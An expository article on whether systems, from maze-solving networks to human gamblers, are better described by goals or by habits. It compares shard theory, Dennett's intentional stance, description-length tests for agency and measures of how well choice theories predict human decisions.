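ROTE's strongest support for the goal-free position comes from agents such as the one that walks left until it hits a wall and then right until it hits another. Saying that this agent wants to reach the left wall and later wants to reach the right one would add nothing to the rule, because the wants would change exactly when the rule changes the agent's direction.

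### Habits in trained networks

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner make the related claim that reinforcement learning does not install a single goal in a brain or an artificial neural network. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, mainly for use in similar circumstances. A baby who tastes juice and enjoys it becomes more likely to reach for juice when it sees some. A learner gradually acquires many such influences on its decisions, called *shards*, each active only in some contexts.

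Suppose someone trains a mechanical walker by rewarding it for every loaf it brings home. It may acquire one shard that turns it towards the smell of bread and another that hurries it home after dark. On a dark evening near an open bakery, its route depends on which shard is stronger. The reward function would describe this walker poorly, and so would either shard alone. A shard can be more than a reflex, since the theory allows shards to influence planning as well as immediate actions.

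The best evidence comes from a small network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues, 2023) identifies eleven channels, or sets of internal signals, that tracked the location of the cheese. By altering these signals, the researchers could partly control where the mouse went.

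This supports the claim that training can leave several competing aims, with context determining which one prevails. It does not show that the network has no goals, because signals that track the cheese and steer the mouse towards it look much like the representation of a goal. Mini and colleagues describe the network as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals. The network is also small and learned one task, and larger systems with more varied training may develop differently.

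Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that such shards would last. He argued in 2022 that a capable system would reflect on its conflicting drives and rework them, and that the result might not resemble the drives its designers had tried to instil. If so, a description in terms of shards could be accurate during training but become inaccurate later.

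The complaint about long lists of biases also applies to shard theory. The theory makes risky predictions only if the observer identifies the shards beforehand, as the work on the maze network began to do. The claim that a system has "no single goal" also has to mean that no *short* reward function predicts its behaviour as well as a list of its habits does, because a reward for following the policy always fits the behaviour.

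## Choosing the description that predicts most for its length

Whether a short reward function describes behaviour better than a list of habits depends on how much each predicts and how long each is. Some philosophers and AI researchers think these are the only grounds for choosing between them. They see a goal and a set of habits as two summaries of the same behaviour, neither of which is what the system "really" has, so they think an observer should use whichever predicts more for its length.

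### Dennett's stances

Dennett set out an early version of this view in *Intentional Systems* (1971). An observer who takes what he calls the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. One who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the make-up and expects the system to do whatever is rational given its supposed beliefs and desires.

Which description predicts more for its length depends on the system. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) illustrate this in *Agents and Devices* with examples based on Dennett's. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why it falls in a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally short. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo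 only reacts to the current board, but describing it mechanically would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

Many people think it is wrong to say that a thermostat wants anything. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter rule, under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A walker who crosses town for bread, bakes at home during a strike and asks a neighbour for a loaf does three different things, and the desire for bread connects them. A thermostat does one thing in response to one kind of event, so the rule would exclude it.

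Dennett compares beliefs and desires to centres of gravity. Taking a chair apart will not reveal its centre of gravity, but the centre of gravity is still useful for predicting whether the chair will tip over. Similarly, beliefs and desires describe an idealised pattern in behaviour, and he called such patterns real in *Real Patterns* (1991). He thought two rival accounts of a person's beliefs and desires were very unlikely to explain the whole history of that person's behaviour equally well, but that if they did, no deeper fact would settle which was right.

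Armstrong and Mindermann look for a further premise to decide whether a walker wants bread or is giving in to temptation. On Dennett's view, there is nothing left to decide if the two accounts predict equally well for their length. That may satisfy someone who only wants to predict the walker, but someone who wants to help the walker still needs to know which account is right.

Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), interprets Dennett as saying that any object is an intentional system if we can usefully predict it by assuming it will behave rationally. He objects that this stance does not allow for irrational agents. For example, an observer who relied on it would have to conclude that a smoker who wishes to quit has no such wish.

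Dennett can answer that the pattern is idealised, so it doesn't have to fit every action. The observer can keep the wish to quit, because it predicts that the smoker will buy nicotine patches and avoid smoky bars. A craving, which is closer to a mechanism, can then explain the cigarettes. But the observer needs a limit on how many lapses to accept before the wish is no longer worth mentioning, just as a list of biases needs a limit.

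### What errors cost in bits

Description length puts a price on lapses. Suppose a system makes N yes/no decisions, and a description takes K bits to state and gets a share ε of those decisions wrong. To reproduce the record exactly, an observer needs the description and a list of its mistakes, which together take about

L = K + N × H(ε)

bits. H(ε) is the *binary entropy*, the average cost per decision of recording whether the prediction was wrong:

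H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If a description mispredicts 10 out of 100 decisions, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of 10 mistakes. Identifying the actual set takes 44 bits, and the formula gives 47.

The table applies the formula to three invented descriptions of one system. The bottom row is for an observer who has no description and just lists the decisions.

| Description | Length in bits | Errors | Bits per decision | Total for 100 decisions | Total for 500 | Total for 2,000 |
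|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 10% | 0.469 | 67 | 254 | 958 |
| Goal plus bias | 60 | 5% | 0.286 | 89 | 203 | 633 |
| Rule table | 200 | 2% | 0.141 | 214 | 271 | 483 |
| None | 0 | – | 1 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |

Adding the bias lengthens the description by 40 bits but saves 0.183 bits per decision, so it reduces the total length after about 219 decisions. The rule table adds another 140 bits and saves another 0.145 per decision, so its total is shorter than that of the goal with the bias after about 966. The goal alone is the best choice for records of 38 to about 219 decisions, although it is the least accurate of the three. With fewer than 38 decisions, the goal saves less than the 20 bits needed to describe it.

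The error rate at which a goal stops being useful therefore depends on how many decisions it covers and how many options each one has. A 20-bit goal and its corrections take fewer bits than a plain list of 100 two-option decisions if the goal gets fewer than about 24 per cent of them wrong. For 1,000 decisions the limit is about 42 per cent, and for 10,000 it is about 47 per cent. The limit never reaches 50 per cent because H(0.5) is 1, which means that correcting a goal that is wrong half the time takes as many bits as the plain list, even before the goal's own 20 bits are added. With four options, random guessing is wrong 75 per cent of the time, so a goal can be wrong more often and still help.

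Beating a plain list is a low standard, though. After 2,000 decisions, the goal in the table still needs fewer than half as many bits as a plain list, but the rule table needs only half as many as the goal. As a record grows, the bits needed to state a description matter less and the bits needed to correct its errors matter more, so the most accurate description eventually needs the fewest bits in total. Someone who wants a quick forecast and someone who has watched a system for years can reasonably describe it differently.

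The formula assumes that errors are scattered at random, which is the case that takes the most bits to describe. Regular errors take fewer bits once the observer has noticed the pattern. Suppose an observer who doesn't know the bakery's opening hours expects the walker to take the long road every evening, and is wrong on 20 evenings out of 100. If those evenings were scattered at random, correcting the record would take about 72 bits. But they are all Fridays, and adding "except on Fridays" might take 15 bits.

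This holds only if the pattern can be described briefly. An 80-bit explanation of the 20 exceptions, with clauses about weather, mood and the day's news, would take more bits than treating them as noise, even if every clause were true. It would save bits only over a longer record. Whether adding biases to a goal shortens the overall description therefore depends less on how often the system errs than on how many bits its errors take to state.

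### A test for agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned a comparison of this kind into a test. They use *agent* for a system that picks a best action for some goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. A *device* is a system that responds directly to its inputs. They combine all the agents under consideration into one mixture and all the devices into another, give each mixture a prior probability of one half, and apply Bayes' rule:

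P(agent | record) = P(record | agents) / (P(record | agents) + P(record | devices))

The observer doesn't have to know the error rate. The agent mixture averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1, and if there are only two options and one of them is best, the probability of a record with m errors in T decisions is

1 / ((T + 1) × the number of ways to place m errors among T decisions)

For 10 errors in 100 decisions, this comes to about 51 bits, compared with 47 for an observer who already knew the error rate was 10 per cent. Not knowing the rate in advance therefore adds less than 4 bits.

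The researchers tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell ahead. This gives 24 possible situations and, with four moves to choose from in each, about 280 trillion possible devices. Devices can also make errors. The researchers then steered the triangle along various paths. The table gives the description length of each path under the two mixtures, converted to bits.

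| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

Each bit of difference doubles the odds. The direct path to a balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy path by almost 100,000 to 1. The clumsy path is better evidence for a goal, despite being less efficient, because its balloon was hard to reach and a device that reacted only to the next cell would have been unlikely to get there.

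The path that changes direction shows how a short addition to a description can replace a lot of noise. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, much of the path looks like error and takes 133 bits to describe, so the device description does better. The researchers then allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability that falls as the path gets longer, which reduced the length to 44 bits. A single switch adds little to the description, but an agent that switched at every step would need a new goal for each move.

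The test can mislead when the triangle moves at random. Listing 100 moves with four options each takes 200 bits, and both descriptions take slightly more. The test still gives a 92 per cent probability that the triangle is a device, because it assumes that one of the two descriptions is right. An observer should also compare the better description with a plain list of the moves.

The results also depend on what the researchers put into each mixture. They mention that one might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that was not among the four goals. A device that could see the whole grid might have predicted the path to the balloons better. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which reflects the observer's background knowledge as well as the system.

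### Who pays for the planner

The agents in the grid have another advantage. Predicting a move from the goal "reach the blue balloon" requires working out the best route, but the test doesn't count the length of the program that does this. The break-even calculation leaves out this kind of program too, which is why the goal takes only 20 bits there.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a general version of the test, in which the devices are all possible programs, weighted by a simplicity prior. Some of these programs contain a planner. Adding a goal to such a program produces a device that behaves exactly like the agent, so

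length as a device ≤ length as an agent + length of a planner

Suppose a planner takes 300 bits to describe. A system with a 20-bit goal then has a device description of at most 320 bits, however complicated its behaviour looks. The agent description can be at most 300 bits shorter, and only because the observer already has the planner and doesn't count its length.

By this measure, the intentional stance shortens descriptions most when an observer uses it repeatedly. Describing 50 people with a separate 200-bit rule table for each takes 10,000 bits. Describing a shared planner once in 300 bits and then a 20-bit goal for each person takes 1,300 bits, so this description would still be shorter after adding thousands of bits to correct its errors. Human observers may not need to describe the planner at all, since they can ask themselves what they would do in the other person's place. The case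 for describing a system by its goal is weaker when the observer will never meet it again or when it plans in an unfamiliar way.

The inequality holds only if computing time is ignored, and a short program that tries every plan can be very slow. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a *speed prior*, which also penalises slow programs. But if devices are penalised for computing time while agents are not penalised for planning time, almost everything may look like an agent. As one possible correction, they propose counting every bit of the goal twice, so that a 20-bit goal counts as 40 bits. They do not derive the factor of two, and a different factor would change the classification of some borderline systems.

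### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing. For each level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. In the standard setting these policies have one adjustable number, the β of the Boltzmann model. The score is

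max over β of E[ Σ (log P_β(action) − log (1 / number of actions)) ]

where the sum runs over all the system's decisions.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. (They use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 out of 0.69.) The score in bits equals 1 − H(0.2), so for a choice between two options like this one, it is the saving per decision from the break-even calculation, before subtracting the length of the goal. A mouse that errs 10 per cent of the time scores 0.53 bits, and one that errs half the time scores 0.

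Beyond 50 per cent the score rises again, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full score for pursuing it. This makes sense for prediction, because an observer who knows that a forecast is always wrong can reverse it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Because the score doesn't penalise length, any policy that never varies its response gets the full score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. That goal is the reward function in one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by having the observer choose what the goal may be about, such as where the mouse ends up, and exclude the actions themselves. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative.

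The score was tested on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The agent followed the best policy for the true reward, with random moves mixed in. One score used the true reward, and the other used the best-fitting reward that a neural network could find. The scores below are in natural units and add up over many moves.

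| Share of moves made at random | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |

In a second experiment, the optimal policy for a goal of one square scored 37.8 for its true reward. If the two experiments are comparable, a small amount of random movement removed most of the evidence for the true goal. A likely reason is that the Boltzmann model gives a low probability to errors that lose a lot of reward. A random step near a cliff loses a lot, so the model can account for it only with a low β, which makes errors likely everywhere. A reward with a smaller penalty for the cliff would fit better. If so, an observer who looked for the best-fitting reward would predict the agent well but be wrong about its goal, because the model doesn't describe the kind of errors the agent made.

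An easy goal also lowers the score, even for a system that makes no errors. When the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well at an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it.

### Interpretations that allow no errors

Some researchers ask whether a goal is consistent with a system instead of how well it predicts the system's behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows the system's internal states and how they change. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) The observer assigns a belief to each internal state. The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs always change as Bayes' rule requires and the system always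 takes the best action given its beliefs and its goal.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer can read as the probability that some hidden condition holds. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is above. This is the best policy for a decision problem that researchers had already solved. A machine that switched at 0.13 would fail the test for this interpretation, no matter how rarely its state fell between 0.1188 and 0.13.

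The definition therefore allows any amount of false belief but no errors of reasoning or choice. The interpretation must be consistent, but it need not match the real world. A walker who avoids imaginary traffic every evening can meet the definition, but one whose only goal is to get home cannot if it knows the road is clear and gives in to temptation once. Biehl and Virgo chose this standard because it allows them to be precise, and they don't claim that real organisms meet it.

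In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ignore internal states and look only at behaviour. An observer interprets the system as having a combined belief and goal, made up of the environment the system takes itself to be in and an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's policy maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that every system has a permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal under some interpretation if and only if it is deterministic.

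The proof attributes to the walker the belief that one wrong turn on any evening would destroy all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an explanation would ever be useful, but their framework gives no reason to prefer a better one. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work casts doubt on whether an observer can tell agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose.

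The theorem shows that the existence of a goal interpretation does not distinguish one system from another. It is a weaker objection to the test, because the test compares probabilities. An interpretation that contains the walker's whole policy is long, so a prior that favours short goals gives it very little weight. The two approaches are more compatible than this dispute suggests, since McGregor and colleagues say that the crucial part missing from their own work is a way to rank interpretations.

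Their framework allows for one kind of imperfection. A system can be the best in a limited class, such as systems without memory. Suppose a driver lives off the second of two identical-looking junctions and can never remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns, she turns too early, and if she never turns, she misses her road. Without memory, her best strategy is to toss a coin at each junction, which gets her home one time in four. An observer who ignored her bad memory would mistake this strategy for noise.

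Apparent errors can also come from misreading the goal. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that has a 90 per cent chance of having already succeeded. If it has, action A would bring a second success. Otherwise, only action B will help. An agent that wants to succeed at least once should choose B, since a second success is worth nothing to it. An observer who thinks it wants as many successes as possible would see B as a mistake, because B helps only in the 10 per cent case.

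| Proposal | What the observer attributes | How much error it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A goal and one error rate | Any rate, as long as the goal still predicts better than the devices do |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal and one β | Any rate, but the score falls to zero at chance level and errors with the wrong pattern lower it sharply |
| Biehl and Virgo | Beliefs for each internal state, and a goal | None in reasoning or choice; beliefs about the world may be false |
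| McGregor and colleagues | A combined belief and goal | None beyond the limits of the class to which the observer assigns the system |

### Whether any of this measures the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such proposals cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model would give a different score. In one of their examples, a mouse wanders in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, whether the mouse searches with determination or wanders at random. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 here, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest score available, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This objection seems harmless, because if no behaviour could affect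 the goal, the mouse's behaviour is no evidence for or against its having that goal, and a score of 0 for every behaviour is correct.

Their example with two mice is more troublesome. If each mouse wants to reach the cheese first, the best move for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. The computation needed to find the best strategies grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. In practice, an observer then can't use the goal to predict what the mice will do, so describing them by that goal saves no bits, however short it is.

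The general conclusion damages Dennett's position less than it seems to, because he claimed only that goals are part of a useful description. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings. Their criticism applies more to anyone who concludes from a high score that they have found a goal inside the system.

It can be hard to tell which goal a system has when one is a more detailed version of another. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. A mouse in a maze may want cheese, or only this kind of cheese. Description length partly settles the question, because an observer can leave out any detail that doesn't improve the predictions enough to justify the extra length. If the maze has only ever contained cheddar, "cheese" and "cheddar" predict the same moves, so the observer should pick whichever is shorter. This choice doesn't show whether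 the mouse would cross the maze for brie. To find out, the observer would have to change the cheese.

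## How well goal-based models predict human choices

Researchers have measured departures from optimal choice more thoroughly in people than in any other system, so human data are the best test of how much a goal can predict. Most of the data concern gambles in which the experimenter states every prize and its probability. Hardly anyone doubts that people prefer more money to less, so the theories disagree mainly about the errors people make.

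### Completeness

A theory's error rate is hard to judge by itself, because some behaviour can't be predicted from the information available. If half of a group takes one gamble and half takes the other, a theory that knows only the gambles can't predict each person's choice. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore ask how much of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline a theory delivers:

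completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. For each gamble, it predicts the average answer that other people gave to that gamble. The table makes no assumptions about people's goals or psychology.

The data on gambles came from 179 students in Zurich, who gave 8,906 answers about 50 gambles with two outcomes each. Each answer was a *certainty equivalent*, the smallest sure payment the student would prefer to the gamble. The expected-utility model had one adjustable number, which set how much the value of money curved. Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory, had four and could also distort the probabilities.

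| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory still makes large errors, but nearly all of them come from differences between students, which a model can't capture with a single prediction per gamble. With the fitted values, the theory treats a 5 per cent chance as almost 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as about 61 per cent. People therefore overpay for gambles they are unlikely to win and underpay for those they are almost certain to win. The curve in the expected-utility model can make someone cautious about both kinds of gamble or bold about both, but it can't make them bold about the first and cautious about the second.

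The baseline for the 11 per cent is itself a goal-based model, because someone who values each gamble at its average payoff is maximising money without error. The 11 per cent therefore measures only the improvement from curving the value of money, not how well goal-based models predict choices overall. It may also be too low, because the formula as printed gives the utility of a gamble instead of the sum of money that has that utility.

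Completeness varies widely between tasks. For games in which two players choose at the same time, Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model where some players choose at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of these. The model was 68 per cent complete for games in which no action was always worse than another, and 97 per cent complete for games in which the best reply to random play was far better than the next best action. This suggests that people make fewer errors when those errors would reduce their payoff more, as the Boltzmann model predicts.

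In a third task, people tried to make up random strings of eight coin flips, and the theories were tested on how well they predicted the last flip from the first seven. Truly random strings would have been unpredictable, so every pattern in what people wrote was an error. The best existing account of this bias captured only 24 per cent of it.

### How much a theory could fit anyway

A high score may only mean that a theory is flexible enough to fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) checks this by fitting prospect theory to 100 randomly generated sets of certainty equivalents for the 25 gambles that involved only gains. In every set, each certainty equivalent lay between the gamble's two prizes, and a plainly better gamble never had a lower one. A theory's *restrictiveness* is its average error on such data as a share of the baseline's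 error. It ranges from 0 for a theory that fits everything to 1 for a theory that does no better than the baseline.

| What the theory can adjust | Completeness on real answers | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of the value of money | 18% | 0.81 |
| Curve and general level of the probability weights | 91% | 0.49 |
| Curve of the value of money and curve of the probability weights | 84% | 0.43 |
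| All three | 95% | 0.29 |

The full theory was, on average, 71 per cent complete on the invented answers, which makes its 95 per cent on real ones much less impressive. A version that distorts the probabilities but leaves out the curved value of money is only four points less complete and rules out considerably more, with a restrictiveness of 0.49 rather than 0.29.

A restrictive theory can also rule out choices that people often make. In the published version of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues add an example, a theory in which people dislike outcomes that disappoint them. This theory is more restrictive than prospect theory but only 27 per cent complete.

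Both measures depend on the cases the researcher chooses. For gambles with three outcomes, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rose to 0.50. *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, by Fudenberg, Gao and You, likewise finds that models look more restrictive over a continuous range of cases than over a finite set. Completeness also measures only how well a theory predicts with its best-fitting settings. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that averages over all the settings that are likely under the theory, so a theory with many badly fitting settings scores lower.

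Neither measure determines how much flexibility a better fit justifies. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) combines them in a description length, much like the break-even calculation for goals and rule tables. The penalty for flexibility grows with the range of records a theory could have fitted well, regardless of how many parameters it has.

In Cueva's simulations, the choice of criterion affected whether people were judged to be biased. He compared expected utility with a theory that distorts probabilities but not the value of money. Each has two adjustable numbers, but the description-length penalty is 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the distortion theory. When the simulated people followed expected utility with some random noise, two standard criteria that only count parameters identified it 48 per cent of the time. In the other cases, relying on those criteria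 would mean attributing a bias to people who had none. Description length identified expected utility 99 per cent of the time.

On the Zurich students' answers, Cueva's method still favours models with distorted probabilities, but simpler ones than full prospect theory. It also favours a simpler model for decisions about waiting. Hyperbolic discounting has a shorter total description than a rival that also allows people to become more impatient over longer delays, although the rival fits one experiment slightly better.

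### From expected utility to an unconstrained network

The Zurich experiment used only 50 gambles, too few to show whether a richer theory would do better across the range of possible choices. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports choices between two gambles for 9,831 problems, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. It then compares a series of models, each dropping an assumption of the one before.

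Expected utility was near the bottom. The researchers kept its formula but used a neural network to learn the utility curve. Prospect theory added a learned curve for the probabilities. The next model could value each gamble in any way that didn't depend on the other gamble. At the top, an unconstrained network received both gambles and predicted the share of people who would choose each.

| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
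|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

If a coin toss is the baseline and the network is close to the best possible, expected utility with noise is about 90 per cent complete on this measure and prospect theory about 93. These figures are much higher than the 11 per cent in Zurich partly because the baseline is lower. They are also based only on which gamble most people preferred, while the Zurich figures depend on the exact price people put on each gamble.

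Peterson and colleagues also measured the squared error of the predicted shares, which is more sensitive. Letting a model value each gamble in any way reduced this error by more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory had. The largest reduction came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other.

Predictions improved only slightly when the utility of a prize could depend on the other prizes in the same gamble, but they improved a great deal when it could depend on the prizes in both gambles. Letting the weight of each probability depend on the other probabilities added little more, and letting every utility and weight depend on all the prizes and probabilities added nothing. That last model had twice as many parameters as the unconstrained network, which probably explains why the extra freedom didn't help.

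This is a problem for any account with a fixed reward function, because such a function gives a prize the same value whatever else is on offer. People's choices depart from this systematically. But accounting for the departure improves accuracy by only two or three points, and Peterson and colleagues achieved most of that improvement while still using utilities.

Their *mixture of theories* has two utility curves and two probability curves, and a small network blends them according to the gambles on offer. One utility curve gives losses extra weight and the other doesn't. One probability curve exaggerates small chances and the other is a straight line. If one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model instead predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse one. The model combines a goal, two context-dependent biases and some noise. It predicts about as well as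 the unconstrained network and needs less data. When the researchers fitted it to individual participants, its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best conventional version of prospect theory.

### Hybrids and Centaur

Another way to combine theory with a fitted predictor is to give the theory's predictions to a learning algorithm. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2019) describes a competition to predict choices in 270 problems. In some, people didn't know the probabilities but could learn from the results of earlier choices.

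One of the organisers' baselines was a version of BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). In this theory, people combine a gamble's average payoff with the results of a few imagined draws, some of them biased. BEAST doesn't use the assumptions of expected utility or prospect theory. A second baseline was a hybrid that fed both the ideas behind BEAST and its predictions to a machine-learning algorithm. The seven hybrid submissions also used both kinds of input.

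Such an algorithm can start from what the theory gets right and use its data to learn the exceptions. According to *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025), hybrids built on BEAST have achieved the best results on the largest available datasets. In Peterson and colleagues' tests, BEAST alone beat the other models when data were scarce but fell behind the unconstrained network as data became plentiful.

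Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) went further towards pure prediction in *Centaur* by training an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. They report that the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts the choices of people it wasn't trained on better than existing cognitive models do.

Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it, in papers such as *Centaur: A model without a theory* and *Not Even Wrong* (2025). Like Christiano's lookup table, Centaur wouldn't show a helper which choices are mistakes.

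A predictor without a theory can still help researchers develop one. Peterson and colleagues compared their unconstrained network with classic theory to find where the theory predicted badly. The largest gaps were in choices where one gamble was worse than the other in every outcome, and in choices between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble. They designed the mixture of theories to handle these cases. Researchers could use Centaur in the same way for other kinds of experiment, but they would still have to write the theory themselves.

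### Distance from consistent choice

All these theories assume something about the form of the goal or the errors. A more direct test is whether *any* stable goal could account for a person's choices. The economist Sydney Afriat developed such a test for purchases, where choices depend on prices and a budget.

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on bread and cheese on each of two days, and the prices change in between.

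| Bundle | Day 1: bread £1, cheese £2 | Day 2: bread £2, cheese £1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2 loaves, 4 cheeses | £10 (bought) | £8 |
| B: 4 loaves, 2 cheeses | £8 | £10 (bought) |

On day 1 the shopper bought A, though the same money would have bought B and two more loaves. On day 2 the shopper bought B, though the same money would have bought A and two more cheeses. If more food is better, the first purchase implies that A is better than B and the second implies the opposite, so no fixed goal makes both purchases optimal.

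Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious such contradictions are. The observer counts a bundle as rejected only if it cost less than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e, up to 1, at which no contradiction remains. Here the rejected bundle cost 80 per cent of the budget each time, so the index is 0.8, which means the choices are consistent if the shopper is allowed to waste up to a fifth of the money. If A had cost £9.50 on day 2, the index would be 0.95, because excusing the smaller mistake would remove the contradiction.

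A person who chooses at random can score well if the budgets leave little room for contradictions. Some economists therefore compare people's scores with those of randomly generated choices. Fudenberg and colleagues say their measure of restrictiveness extends this idea.

The index detects only inconsistency. A shopper who gives in to the same temptation every day can still score a perfect 1.

### Which description wins as data grow

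Peterson and colleagues found that compact theories written by researchers tended to predict choices best on datasets the size of earlier experiments. With more data, the learned curves overtook the traditional ones, and the unconstrained network eventually overtook both. Among the theories of bias, cumulative prospect theory predicted better than the simpler original on small datasets but worse on large ones, so its popularity may be partly due to the small size of earlier experiments.

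The break-even calculation predicts roughly this order, with a goal first, then a goal with biases, then a fitted predictor. The evidence for the first step is weaker, because distorted probabilities are so common that Kahneman and Tversky could show them with two questions. The last step also needs qualifying, because the mixture of theories matched the network even on the full dataset. The "as if" critique applies to the mixture too.

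As with gambles, a neural network predicted people's choices in two-player games better than the leading theories did. The result comes from *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), which analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games.

Even so, these gambles and games are a narrow sample of human behaviour. People finish each one in moments and can see every payoff. The choice of problems also affects how biased people look. Peterson and colleagues found that people exaggerated small chances much less than they usually do in studies of prospect theory, partly because the problems in the new study covered a wider range than the classic ones.

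In these experiments, the researchers could assume that people wanted money and had to work out only how they tried to get it. Usually the goal is unknown too, as it is for someone observing the walker at the fork.

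## Which description holds when the situation changes

If the walker moved to another town, the rule "take the long road from Monday to Thursday" would be useless, because the new town has neither road. "It wants bread" would still predict that the walker will look for a bakery. This is the usual argument for describing a system by its goal, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A slight change in the surroundings, such as less reliable movement, can make a learned policy unusable, but the reward function still applies.

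### The cost of restating a description

In a single environment, the 200-bit rule table needed fewer bits than the 60-bit goal with a bias after about 966 decisions. Suppose an observer now follows the system through M environments, with n decisions in each, and has to write a new rule table every time. The totals in bits are

Goal plus bias: 60 + M × n × 0.286

Rule table: M × (200 + n × 0.141)

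and they are equal when

n = (200 − 60/M) / 0.145

As the number of environments grows, the break-even point approaches 1,379 decisions in each. This assumes that the bias carries over, which it may not. A walker that gives in to the smell of bread may do so in any town, but a habit of misjudging one junction applies only in the town where that junction is. If the observer can reuse only the 20-bit goal and must restate the 40-bit bias in each environment, the break-even point rises only to about 1,103.

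| Environments | New rule table each time | New rule table and new bias each time | Everything carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 966 | 966 | 966 |
| 2 | 1,172 | 1,034 | 483 |
| 10 | 1,338 | 1,090 | 97 |
| Very many | 1,379 | 1,103 | Close to 0 |

The gain is modest when an observer watches each environment for a long time, but it matters a lot at the start. A new rule table saves bits over a plain list only after about 233 decisions, while the goal and bias save bits from the first decision. After 100 decisions in a new environment, the goal and bias have added 29 bits to the total, compared with 100 for a plain list and 214 for a new rule table.

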